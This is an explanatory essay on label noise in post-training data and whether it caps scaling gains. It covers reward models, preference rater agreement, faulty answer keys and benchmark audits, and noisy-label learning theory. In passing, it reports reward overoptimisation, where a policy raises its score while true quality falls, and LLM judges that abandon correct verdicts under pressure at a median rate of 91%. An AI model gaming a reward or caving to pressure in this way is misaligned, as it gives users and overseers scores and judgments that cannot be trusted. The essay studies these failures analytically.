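# Can Label Noise in Post-Training Data Cap the Gains from Scale?

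## Post-training labels, their errors, and what a cap would look like

Label noise is any gap between the label recorded in a training set and the label a careful, informed judge would give. Most of the labels used to train large language models come late in training. In pretraining, which involves no labeling, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model does little besides continue text. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant using example answers, people's choices between answers, and verdicts from automatic checkers, and all three contain errors.

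These labels have a large effect for their number. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors to write and rank answers for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. Raters then preferred the answers of a post-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On that measure, tens of thousands of labelled prompts outweighed a hundredfold difference in size. Most of the raters came from the team that had produced the labels, so shared tastes may have helped, although contractors who had supplied no training data preferred the new models at about the same rate. If good labels help this much, bad ones could do a lot of harm, so it matters whether more scale overcomes their errors or is limited by them.

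### What the label is at each stage

In supervised fine-tuning, the first stage, the developer pairs each prompt with an example answer and trains the model to give every token of that answer a higher probability. The label is the whole answer. It may contain a false date or a bug in a program, and the model is trained to imitate these errors exactly as it is trained to imitate the rest. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts. The openly documented recipe in *Tulu 3* (2024) used about a million examples, mostly written by other models, so many of the errors at this stage now come from other models. Lambert thinks later stages can repair some of this noise.

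Writing an ideal answer is slow, and for a quality such as tone there may be no single ideal answer to write. Comparing two answers is often much easier, as Liu, Shi and Sun point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey for statisticians that shares its main title with Lambert's book. So raters see two answers to one prompt and pick the better one. The record of that choice is a preference pair, and its label is a single bit: which answer won. From many such pairs the developer trains a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

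P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scored answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training minimises −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over the pairs, which raises the score of the answer recorded as chosen relative to the other.

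The formula can account for mistakes on close calls, such as raters picking the worse of two close answers a quarter of the time, but not for mistakes that raters make at a constant rate however obvious the choice. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early work on training from comparisons, therefore added a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. With that change, the predicted chance of a right choice never exceeds 95%.

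Reinforcement learning follows. The model now writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones likelier. Researchers call the model in this role the policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers. The developer maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, E is the average over prompts and answers, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. A larger β makes movement more costly. A developer can also fix the permitted distance directly, as a divergence budget.

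The label at this stage is the reward model's score, and no person checks it. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Rater errors reach the policy indirectly, through what the reward model has learned from them. Training a policy too hard against an imperfect score can raise the score while true quality falls, a failure called overoptimisation. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and fits the policy directly to the preference pairs, but it uses the same labels and makes the same Bradley-Terry assumption.

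Developers can drop the reward model when a program can check the answer. *Tulu 3* named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A verification function compares the answer with a key, or runs code against tests, and returns the reward. The label is the key or the set of tests. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says the model's developers chose RLVR because they could check the answer to every prompt with a program, and so avoid a reward model whose noise might overwhelm the training signal.

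That removes one source of noise but leaves others. An answer key can be wrong, and a checker can reject a right answer in an unfamiliar form. Lambert says RLVR also goes over the same questions hundreds or thousands of times. One wrong key can therefore produce the wrong reward repeatedly.

The stages no longer run in a simple sequence, either. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1, it took answers from a version partway through reinforcement learning, filtered them, and built a fine-tuning set of about 800,000 examples. In such a process, an answer containing an error that the filter missed would become a fine-tuning example.

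### Random, input-dependent and systematic error

A rater who prefers the left of two summaries may click on the right one by mistake. This kind of error is random, meaning that it doesn't depend on what the answers contain. Researchers imitate it by flipping labels with a fixed probability. *B-Pref* (2021) did this with simulated raters, and Im and Li (2025) analysed such flips mathematically in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*

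Input-dependent error is more likely on some questions than on others, usually the hard or ambiguous ones. If a rater has four minutes to choose between two long proofs, one with a gap in the middle, the label is close to a guess, but the same rater can label an easy pair reliably. Im and Li model this by dividing the true score gap by a constant ω before applying the Bradley-Terry formula. With ω at 1, a rater errs on 12% of pairs whose true scores differ by 2, and on 45% of pairs whose true scores differ by 0.2. Classification researchers call this instance-dependent noise, and *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives medical image diagnosis as the standard case, since the reliability of a label depends on the difficulty of the image.

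Systematic error favours the same feature every time. For example, raters who like long answers will choose a padded reply over a short one that is correct and complete. Lambert reports that early preference training lengthened answers, with marginal gains in the rankings.

Strictly speaking, errors caused by a preference for long answers also depend on the input, but they all favour the longer answer, so extra labels do not cancel them. If three raters each err independently and at random 20% of the time, their majority vote errs 10.4% of the time. If all three prefer long answers, their majority vote is still biased towards long answers.

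*Model-agnostic information transfer* gives a formal condition close to this distinction. For a two-way label, the error rates on truly positive and truly negative cases must sum to less than 1 at every input, so that the label is informative everywhere and not just on average. Random flips below 50% always meet this condition, and they leave the right answer ahead in expectation. Labels from raters who choose by length alone fail it, because they carry no information about quality. A milder bias can meet the condition and still do damage. If raters pick the long answer in 60% of comparisons on a pair where the short answer is better, the majority label on that pair tends to be wrong, and adding raters makes a wrong majority more likely.

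The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that most methods assumed that labeling errors don't depend on the input, because errors that do are hard to model. Good results on randomly flipped labels may therefore not carry over to raters whose mistakes cluster on hard questions.

Two careful raters can also disagree without either making a mistake. Lambert illustrates style with a user who is panicking about a presentation and could get either a blunt, practical reply or a warm, reassuring one. By the definition above, disagreement over which reply is better is not label noise, but it can produce the same data as label noise. A 60/40 split might come from raters who all want the warm reply and err 40% of the time, or from a population whose preferences divide 60 to 40. The Bradley-Terry model fits both with the same score gap, about 0.4.

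Liu and colleagues think the main difficulty here is deciding whether to estimate an average over everyone, the preferences of a subgroup, or a separate reward for each person. They regard differences between users in PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many language models, as signal. A developer who "cleans" such data by replacing minority labels with the majority's deletes the minority's preferences without correcting any errors.

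### Three kinds of scale and four possible effects

"Scale" is just as ambiguous. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) distinguishes the number of parameters, the amount of training data, and the training compute, which is roughly six times the parameters times the tokens processed. In a single pass over the data, the first two determine the third, but post-training can add compute without adding data. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) did this by making repeated passes over a fixed set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, using up to 100,000 hours of processor time. The claim that scale fixes noise could therefore be true of fresh labels but false of further passes over old ones. Whether it holds for bigger models is a separate question.

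A common way to describe the response of error to scale is a floor plus a term that shrinks as a power of scale:

error(s) = E + A · s^(−α)

Here s is one of the three kinds of scale, E is the floor, A sets the size of the part that scale can remove, and α sets how fast that part shrinks as s grows. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) fitted pretraining runs with a version that has separate terms for parameters and data. It took E to be the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that no model can remove.

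Label noise could change this curve in four ways. The numbers below are invented, in per cent, and start from a floor of 2, an A of 20 and an α of 0.5.

| Effect of noise | Curve | s = 1 | s = 100 | s = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 + 20·s^(−0.5) | 22.0 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| Each gain costs more | 2 + 40·s^(−0.5) | 42.0 | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| Flatter slope | 2 + 20·s^(−0.25) | 22.0 | 8.3 | 4.0 |
| Higher floor (a cap) | 10 + 20·s^(−0.5) | 30.0 | 12.0 | 10.2 |
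| Error rises with scale | 2 + 20·s^(−0.5) + 0.5·s^0.3 | 22.5 | 6.0 | 10.1 |

At s = 100, the curve where each gain takes more scale and the curve that later turns upward are both at 6.0. At s = 10,000, the curve with a raised floor and the curve that turns upward differ by a tenth of a point. A measurement at one scale cannot distinguish these cases, so an experiment needs measurements at several scales to support a claim about a cap.

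In the mildest case, label noise only increases the scale needed to reach a given error. Multiplying A by k multiplies the required scale by k^(1/α), so doubling A when α is 0.5 quadruples it. A developer with enough resources can still reach the same error. Im and Li's theory predicts this outcome when good and bad answers are easy to tell apart. In their result, error stays near zero for any flip rate up to one half minus a margin, which shrinks roughly as √(log n / n) for n preference pairs. Noisier labels therefore require more pairs, but with enough pairs the error stays near zero for any flip rate below one half. The result applies to short training runs and assumes that the model's internal representations cluster in a particular way.

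A flatter slope is worse because the harm grows with scale. *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression* (Cui, Loureiro and colleagues, 2021) analyzes an example in kernel ridge regression, a method that fits a function to data with a penalty on complexity and that theorists use as a tractable stand-in for neural networks. Suppose that with clean labels the error falls as n^(−k), where n is the number of examples. With random label noise and the best choice of complexity penalty, the error falls at that rate at first and later slows to n^(−k/(1+k)). If k is 2, a hundredfold increase in data cuts the error 10,000-fold in the early regime and about 22-fold in the late one. The slowdown comes later when there is less noise, and with very little noise it appears only with an extremely large amount of data.

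*Error Scaling Laws for Kernel Classification under Source and Capacity Conditions* (2022) found a similar crossover for binary labels and observed one on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), however, noise eventually makes error fall in proportion to one over the number of examples, which limits the gains only if error would otherwise have fallen faster.

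Strictly, a cap is a level of true performance that more scale of a stated kind does not raise while label noise stays the same. Cui and colleagues also found a cap of this kind. When the complexity penalty is too weak, the model fits the noise, and error levels off at a value set by the noise variance, no matter how many examples are added. Their error measure already excludes noise in the test labels, so the plateau reflects a real limit on performance. With a stronger penalty, error keeps falling slowly on the same noisy training data, so the training method determines whether there is a cap.

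A plateau alone also doesn't show that label errors are limiting performance. Khatri and colleagues describe reinforcement learning runs with an S-shaped curve that has one parameter for the ceiling and others for how fast the run approaches it. Using higher numerical precision in the model's final layer, with the labels unchanged, raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61% of problems solved.

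The floor-plus-power formula cannot produce a rising error, so the last row of the table adds a term that grows. Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, found such a rise in image classifiers. As they widened the networks, test loss fell and then, when there was enough label noise relative to the number of examples, rose again, in some cases with only 20% of the labels wrong. In their theory, the part of the error that comes from fitting noise grows with width. More data eased the problem. Stronger regularisation (penalties on large weights) and methods designed for noisy labels made the rise more pronounced, because they helped medium-sized networks most.

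*Unified Neural Network Scaling Laws and Scale-time Equivalence* (2024) found a similar split. The harm from added label noise persisted or grew with model size and training time, but on two digit-recognition datasets it almost vanished at the largest amount of data. All these networks learned their task from the noisy labels. A language model already has most of its knowledge before post-training, so these experiments don't establish that a reversal would occur in post-training, only that it is a possibility to test.

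### The ceiling that noisy test labels create

Everything so far concerns true performance, which nobody observes directly. Test sets have label errors of their own. Take questions with two possible answers, let a be the model's true accuracy, and suppose that random errors have flipped a share e of the test labels. The model scores when it is right and the label is right, and also when both are wrong:

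measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

With e at 25%, a perfect model scores 75% and a model that is right 90% of the time scores 70%, so a real gain of ten points appears as only five. A team that watched only this test would see its models' scores level off at 75% and might well conclude that scale had stopped working. If the team knows e, it can calculate true accuracy, a, as (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e). On questions with open-ended answers, a model's wrong answer rarely matches an incorrect key by chance, so measured accuracy is close to a(1 − e).

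Corrected test sets show how large the effect can be. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) studies the task of identifying which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence. Experts revised the test labels, which gave 211 items a new label. Under the new labels, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gained 190 correct answers on those items and lost 5. A model that had memorised the old labels would have lost more correct answers than it gained.

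*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from physicists' audits of six physics tests. After the audit of Humanity's Last Exam, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on physics questions rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. That comparison is loose because the auditors checked only questions the model had failed and dropped the defective ones, which cut the set from 202 questions to 116. Any defective question the model had "passed" stayed in. CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, gives a cleaner comparison because the experts kept 49 of its 50 questions, repaired 29 of those, and used the same grading method before and after. The score on that test rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Some of the faults in other tests were trivial. For example, one automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent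 √6P/18.

The formula assumes that the model's mistakes and the test's mistakes are independent. A model that shares the test's mistakes can score above the supposed ceiling while being less accurate than other models. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found a likely example, a leading reward model that matched 78% of the wrong labels the audit detected, compared with 38% for its peers. Either the test had leaked into the model's training data or its developers had tuned the model too closely to it.

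Bias in the test labels can also hide progress. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million preference pairs from a question-and-answer forum. With more data and larger models, test loss fell steadily on tests of spotting deliberately flawed answers but showed no trend on tests of subjective preference. Wang and colleagues suggest that their models became more neutral about style as they grew, while some of the subjective tests favour answers that are longer or richer in style. If so, the lack of a trend comes from a systematic error in the test labels. It could equally come from real disagreement among raters or a limit in what models can learn from forum votes, and the test scores alone are not enough to tell which.

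## How often post-training labels are wrong

Researchers have no single error rate for post-training labels because they have no set of correct labels to compare them with. For preferences, they mostly measure how often raters agree with each other or with their own earlier judgments. For tasks with checkable answers, they can relabel the data by hand, and one such audit found that most of the original labels were wrong.

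### Agreement between raters

The best-known older figures come from a 2020 dataset of about 65,000 human judgments on pairs of summaries. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) reports that the dataset's annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. Taking the most common choice of three annotators raised agreement to 77%.

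Turning agreement into an error rate takes an assumption. Suppose every pair has one right answer and two raters each err independently with probability e. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

An agreement rate of 72% then implies that each rater errs on about 17% of pairs. Agreement is lower for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's widely used set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its raters, which implies an error rate of about a quarter.

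These conversions may understate the true error rate because annotators who share a bias, such as a preference for longer responses, can agree on the wrong label. They may also overstate it because the formula counts differences in taste as mistakes.

### Disagreement that is not error

Differences in taste are common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual votes behind two datasets whose publishers had previously released only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Agreement between raters, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as contested if the raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference.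 By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested.

Three authors then read 50 contested pairs from each dataset and assigned causes for the disagreement, often several to a pair. Length was the most common cause, in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Other common causes were formatting, taste in creative writing, and prompts that raters could reasonably read in different ways. Only 14% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs involved mistakes in the answers, such as invented facts, which some raters may have missed. That is between 5% and 6% of all pairs in each dataset. The estimate is rough, and it leaves out any pair where every rater missed the same mistake.

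In the summary data, by contrast, agreement among researchers rose to about 95% when they talked their comparisons over, so many of their disagreements may have been oversights that a second look could fix. But discussion also pressures people to conform, and a summary can be checked against its source text, unlike a poem written on request.

Standard reward models are about as confident on pairs where raters disagreed as on pairs where they agreed. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on the majority label for each pair. On MultiPref, the average predicted probability for the model's preferred answer was 0.786 when no rater opposed the majority and 0.798 when the pair was contested. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 0.751 and 0.722. Majority labels make this likely because a three-to-one vote and a unanimous vote produce the same label. But training on every individual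 vote didn't help much. The models were less confident overall, and on MultiPref they still gave agreed and contested pairs almost the same probability (0.669 and 0.663).

A reward model that predicts a mean and a variance for each answer did help. It can represent an answer that some people love and others dislike. Given two pairs from MultiPref, one that annotators agreed on and one that they didn't, this model identified the contested pair 62% of the time. The standard model did so 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

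### Automatic estimates of noise

Some published noise rates are software estimates. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab on five common datasets. Cleanlab flags labels that conflict with a trained classifier's confident predictions.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.44% |
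| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

The figures in the last column are not error rates. A classifier that can barely predict the labels will contradict nearly half of them whether or not they are right, so the 48% for SHP, which infers preferences from votes on Reddit, may mostly measure how unpredictable those votes are. For HH-RLHF, Pan and colleagues score single answers rather than pairs. Their sample count is twice the roughly 161,000 comparisons in the training set, so they may have split each comparison into one "good" answer and one "bad" one. If so, a decent answer that lost to a better one would look mislabelled even though the rater chose correctly.

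The low figures are no more reassuring, because if raters always prefer the longer answer, a classifier will learn that preference and flag none of the resulting errors. Wu reports that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback went unnoticed for months, until someone inspected the data by hand, and that fixing the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples.

### The same rater, asked again

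Comparing raters with themselves removes differences in taste between people. Wu adapted a psychology experiment in which people choose between two faces and then explain a choice they did not make. Fifty participants compared pairs of AI answers and justified each choice on a second page. In four trials per participant, the second page showed the rejected answer as if it were the chosen one. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant chose an answer linking the name "morning star" to Venus, then was shown the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate.

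The swap came after the choice, so 91% is not a rate of wrong labels. The second page also showed only one answer, so the experiment partly tested memory. It does suggest that asking raters to explain their choices is a poor way to catch bad labels, since people wrote equally long explanations for choices they hadn't made. The participants' own choices matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56% of the time, which is a more direct sign of problems with the labels.

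Language models, which now supply many preference labels, are instead prone to changing their choice under pressure. Of the 15 models Wu tested as judges, nine almost always objected when falsely told they had chosen the other answer. But when Wu reported their choice correctly and pressed them to change it, the median rate of changing was 91% across 13 models.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated nearly the same thing twice. They found 683 such pairs of ratings in PRISM, and in 136 of them (20%) the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same exchange, "Hello" and a routine greeting in reply, three times and gave it scores of 10, 50 and 100.

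Ghafouri and colleagues' second dataset, PluriHarms, contains people's ratings of how harmful prompts are. They report differences of at least 15 points in 36% of its near-repeats, but that figure includes pairs in which one prompt really was more harmful than the other. Three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording provide cleaner evidence. In those, 29% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One rater gave a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

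### Answer keys and tests

BIRD is a text-to-SQL dataset that pairs plain-English questions with reference database queries written by people. For *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked a random sample of 600 items from BIRD's training set. One author proposed a correction for each item and a second checked it, repeating the process until the check passed, with another author settling conflicts. They found errors in 372 items, or 62%, which implies a rate between about 58% and 66% for the whole training set if sampling error is the only source of uncertainty. The two judgments weren't independent, because the second author saw the first one's correction, but earlier audits of BIRD had also found errors in more than half of the items. Training on the uncorrected items lowered accuracy by 5 to 12%.

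Text-to-SQL labels are probably wrong more often than most, because English questions are often ambiguous and the right query depends on details of the data. In mathematics, Zhu and Kang wanted a training set made up entirely of wrong answers. They started with one that earlier researchers had built from a small model's failed attempts at problems in the DeepScaleR training set. Of the first 20 "wrong" answers they read, eight were right.

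They then had GPT-5 Pro list every acceptable answer to each problem, and removed any supposedly wrong answer that matched one, which took out 16.4% of the set. In some cases the key gave only one of several valid answers, and in others the checker failed to match a right answer written in a different form. A few of the removed answers may have been wrong, since GPT-5 Pro makes mistakes. The 16.4% is also a share of *rejected* answers, so it doesn't measure how many DeepScaleR keys are faulty.

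Tests for coding problems can reject correct programs and accept wrong ones. Competition sites rarely publish their tests, so dataset builders generate their own. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined the tests in CodeContests, a popular training set whose tests come from randomly altering existing ones. Some of the altered inputs break the rules of the problem, such as a graph with a cycle when the problem rules out cycles, and a correct program can fail on them. Other test sets are too easy and let wrong programs through. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the tests and checked both versions against 1.72 million submissions with known verdicts. At the same accuracy thresholds, the rebuilt version had twice as many usable problems.

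Even professionally written tests can miss wrong programs. *Codehacks* (2025) describes a study of AtCoder, a programming competition site, in which extra random tests showed that the site had accepted at least one wrong program for 43.1% of problems. The share of all verdicts that were wrong could be far smaller.

Tests for realistic software work look worse. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI examined a benchmark of bugs from open-source projects. It audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject working solutions. That makes at least about 16% of the whole benchmark faulty. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks are also broken. Developers use both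 benchmarks for evaluation, but training tasks built the same way could have the same faults.

### Which errors look random

Random errors strike easy and hard pairs at the same rate, which makes it possible to put a limit on them. In the summary data, researchers agreed on about 80% of the easiest comparisons, between a model's summary and one written by a person, and on about 65% of the hardest, between two summaries from the same model. By the formula above, those are error rates of 11% and 23%. So even if every error on the easy pairs was random, roughly half of the errors on the hard ones came from the difficulty of the pair. (This treats all disagreement as error, which is generous to the idea that labels are noisy.)

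The clearest candidates for random error are slips and ratings of things nobody has a view on. Examples include the three scores for "Hello" and the scores of 47 and then 1 that a PRISM user gave to a reply that merely repeated the prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues put 29 of the 44 large differences they found between ratings of identical content into these two groups, although the sorting required judgment.

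The errors of inconsistent harm raters don't look random. The less consistent half of PluriHarms raters scored prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, and dropping highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. I would not put too much weight on either number, because a rater who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, and dropping raters at random would also flip some close votes. Still, if careless raters do lean towards leniency, that part of their error is systematic.

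Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest another source of systematic bias. Raters under sustained stress, for instance from reading distressing material, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. The paper offers a hypothesis, illustrative numbers and a plan for a pilot study, but no data on raters or models. The pilot would test the proposed measurements, not whether stress has any effect.

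The paper's arithmetic does show why such a bias would matter. If a share f of labels comes from stressed raters, and stress shifts their chance of choosing a given answer by δ, the average chance across all labels shifts by f × δ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, the shift is 3 points, however many labels the developer collects under the same conditions. Shared working conditions could also correlate raters' judgments, so a large workforce would supply less information than its size suggests. In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

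Errors in answer keys and tests are the least random. A fixed checker always returns the same verdict for the same answer, and its mistakes are tied to particular questions, as Zhu and Kang point out in criticising methods that assume otherwise. Some of these errors also favour a particular kind of answer. For example, a test set with only small inputs will pass programs that are too slow for large ones, on every problem where speed matters.

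## What theory says about random label errors

Suppose careful judges would prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and each recorded label has probability e of being wrong, whatever the two answers contain. The record favours A when a judge chose A and no error occurred, or when a judge chose B and an error reversed the choice. The probability q of a recorded win for A is therefore

q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

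Subtracting one half from both sides gives q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½). When e is below one half, p and q lie on the same side of one half, so the answer that careful judges prefer also wins most of the recorded comparisons. If judges choose A 80% of the time and errors reverse a quarter of the labels, A still wins 65% of the recorded comparisons. At e = ½, every pair splits evenly and the labels carry no information.

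### The cost in extra labels

With n labels on one pair, the observed share of wins for A has a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/n), or about 1/(2√n) for a close call. Noise at rate e multiplies the expected share's distance from one half by (1 − 2e). Because the standard error falls only with the square root of n, restoring the same confidence takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels, which is about 1.6 times as many at 10% noise, 4 times at 25%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%.

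The agreement rate between raters gives the same multiplier, because 1/(1 − 2e)² equals 1/(2 × agreement − 1) when the raters' errors are independent. If all disagreement were random error, the 72% agreement in the 2020 summary data would mean a developer needs 2.3 times as many labels as with perfect raters, and the 63% agreement on HH-RLHF would mean 3.8 times as many. A well-funded developer can afford that many labels.

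The factor assumes that errors are independent and equally likely on every pair and in both directions, and it is accurate only when preferences are nearly even. When p is 60%, putting the observed share three standard errors from one half takes about 216 clean labels, or 891 if a quarter of them are wrong, which is 4.1 times as many. For clearer preferences, the multiplier is larger but the totals are small. When p is 90%, it takes about 5 clean labels or 47 noisy ones.

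A reward model learns a rule from many pairs, usually with one label each, rather than from repeated labels on one pair. In *Learning in the Presence of Corruption*, van Rooyen and Williamson (2015) prove that if a learner chooses from a finite set of rules and its error falls as 1/√n when it trains on clean labels, its error also falls as 1/√n when it trains on randomly flipped labels. With the flipped labels, it needs at most 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels for the same guarantee. They also show that every method needs at least 1/(1 − 2e) times as many, which is 2 times at 25% noise and 5 times at 40%. They don't know whether the gap between their general bounds is real or comes from their proof techniques. For close calls on a single pair, the calculation above gives the squared factor.

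On the more cautious of van Rooyen and Williamson's two rankings, labels with 25% random errors are a better purchase than clean ones if they cost less than a quarter as much. On the more optimistic ranking, they are a better purchase if they cost less than half as much.

When one of the available rules is exactly right, error on clean labels can fall faster, as 1/n. Random flips preserve that rate if the set of rules is finite, but not quite for some richer sets. Gentile and Helmbold (1998), in *Improved Lower Bounds for Learning from Noisy Examples*, study problems such as finding a flat boundary between two classes of points. The number of examples needed to reach an error of ε grows as 1/ε with clean labels, and at least as (1/ε) · log(1/ε) with a constant rate of random flips. Lowering the target error from 10% to 0.1% triples that logarithm, so as the target gets stricter, learning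 from noisy labels takes gradually more examples relative to learning from clean ones.

### Compressed Bradley-Terry scores

Given enough labels on a pair, training moves the reward model's score gap towards log(q/(1 − q)), where q is the probability that the recorded label favours the better answer. Without noise, this equals the true gap. If random errors flip labels with probability e, q never exceeds 1 − e, so the fitted gap never exceeds log((1 − e)/e), however much better one answer is.

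| True score gap | Fitted gap, 10% errors | 25% errors | 40% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.40 |
| No limit | 2.20 | 1.10 | 0.41 |

Small gaps shrink by a factor of about 1 − 2e. Large gaps approach the ceiling, so at 10% noise a true gap of 6 looks only slightly bigger than a true gap of 3. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the ceiling in a small simulation. They trained a reward model on repeated labels for one pair whose right answer was certain, and flipped 20% or 40% of the labels. The model's probability for the right answer settled near 80% with 20% flipped and near 60% with 40% flipped.

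Compression does no harm when a developer uses the reward model only to pick the better of two answers, because the order is intact. It can matter in reinforcement learning, which weighs the reward against β times the distance the policy has moved. If every gap shrinks by the same factor, the developer can lower β to compensate, but no value of β restores the difference between a good answer and an excellent one once both have reached the maximum reward.

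The correct order is guaranteed only for answers that raters compared directly. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that score gaps add up, but gaps compressed by noise don't. For example, suppose that labels have 10% noise and that A is truly 6 points better than C, B is 2.5 points better than D, and D is 2.5 points better than C. If raters compare only those three pairs, the model places A 2.2 points above C, B 1.65 points above D, and D 1.65 points above C, which puts B 3.3 points above C. The model then ranks B above A, although A is better by 1 point, and more labels on the same three pairs won't correct the error. Real reward models link answers mostly through shared features rather than chains of comparisons, so the example shows only that such reversals are possible.

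### Correcting the loss

A developer who knows the error rate can remove the distortion, at least on average. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, replace the ordinary training loss with a corrected one. For equal error rates in both directions it is

corrected loss = [(1 − e) · loss on the recorded label − e · loss on the opposite label] / (1 − 2e)

Averaging over the two possible records, with weights 1 − e and e, cancels the loss on the wrong label and leaves exactly the loss on the true one.

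Correcting the loss increases its variance. Suppose that e is 25% and the model gives the true label a probability of 90%, for an ordinary loss of 0.105. The corrected loss is −0.99 when the recorded label is right and 3.40 when it is wrong. These average to 0.105, but a small batch of noisy labels gives a much less precise estimate than a small batch of clean ones. In Natarajan and colleagues' guarantee, the term that shrinks with more data carries an extra factor of 1/(1 − 2e). That term typically shrinks as 1/√n, so the number of labels needed again grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)². Correction therefore removes bias but does not reduce the number of noisy labels needed.

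A learner that only counts mistakes needs no correction when good and bad answers are mislabelled at the same rate. Van Rooyen and Williamson show that the corrected count is then the ordinary count shifted and rescaled, so the same rule minimises both. Correction matters when the two error rates differ, or when the size of the scores matters. Suppose a checker rejects 30% of good answers and accepts 10% of bad ones. An answer that careful judges would pass with probability p is recorded as a pass with probability 0.1 + 0.6p, where 0.6 is the checker's Youden's index. That probability exceeds one half only when p exceeds two thirds, so a learner that follows the majority of the records will fail every answer with p between one half and two thirds, no matter how many labels it has. No answers fall in this range if every answer is clearly right or clearly wrong. Natarajan and colleagues prove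 that moving the threshold, here to a recorded pass rate of 40%, fixes the problem. On artificial data, their methods reached over 88% accuracy with 40% of the training labels corrupted.

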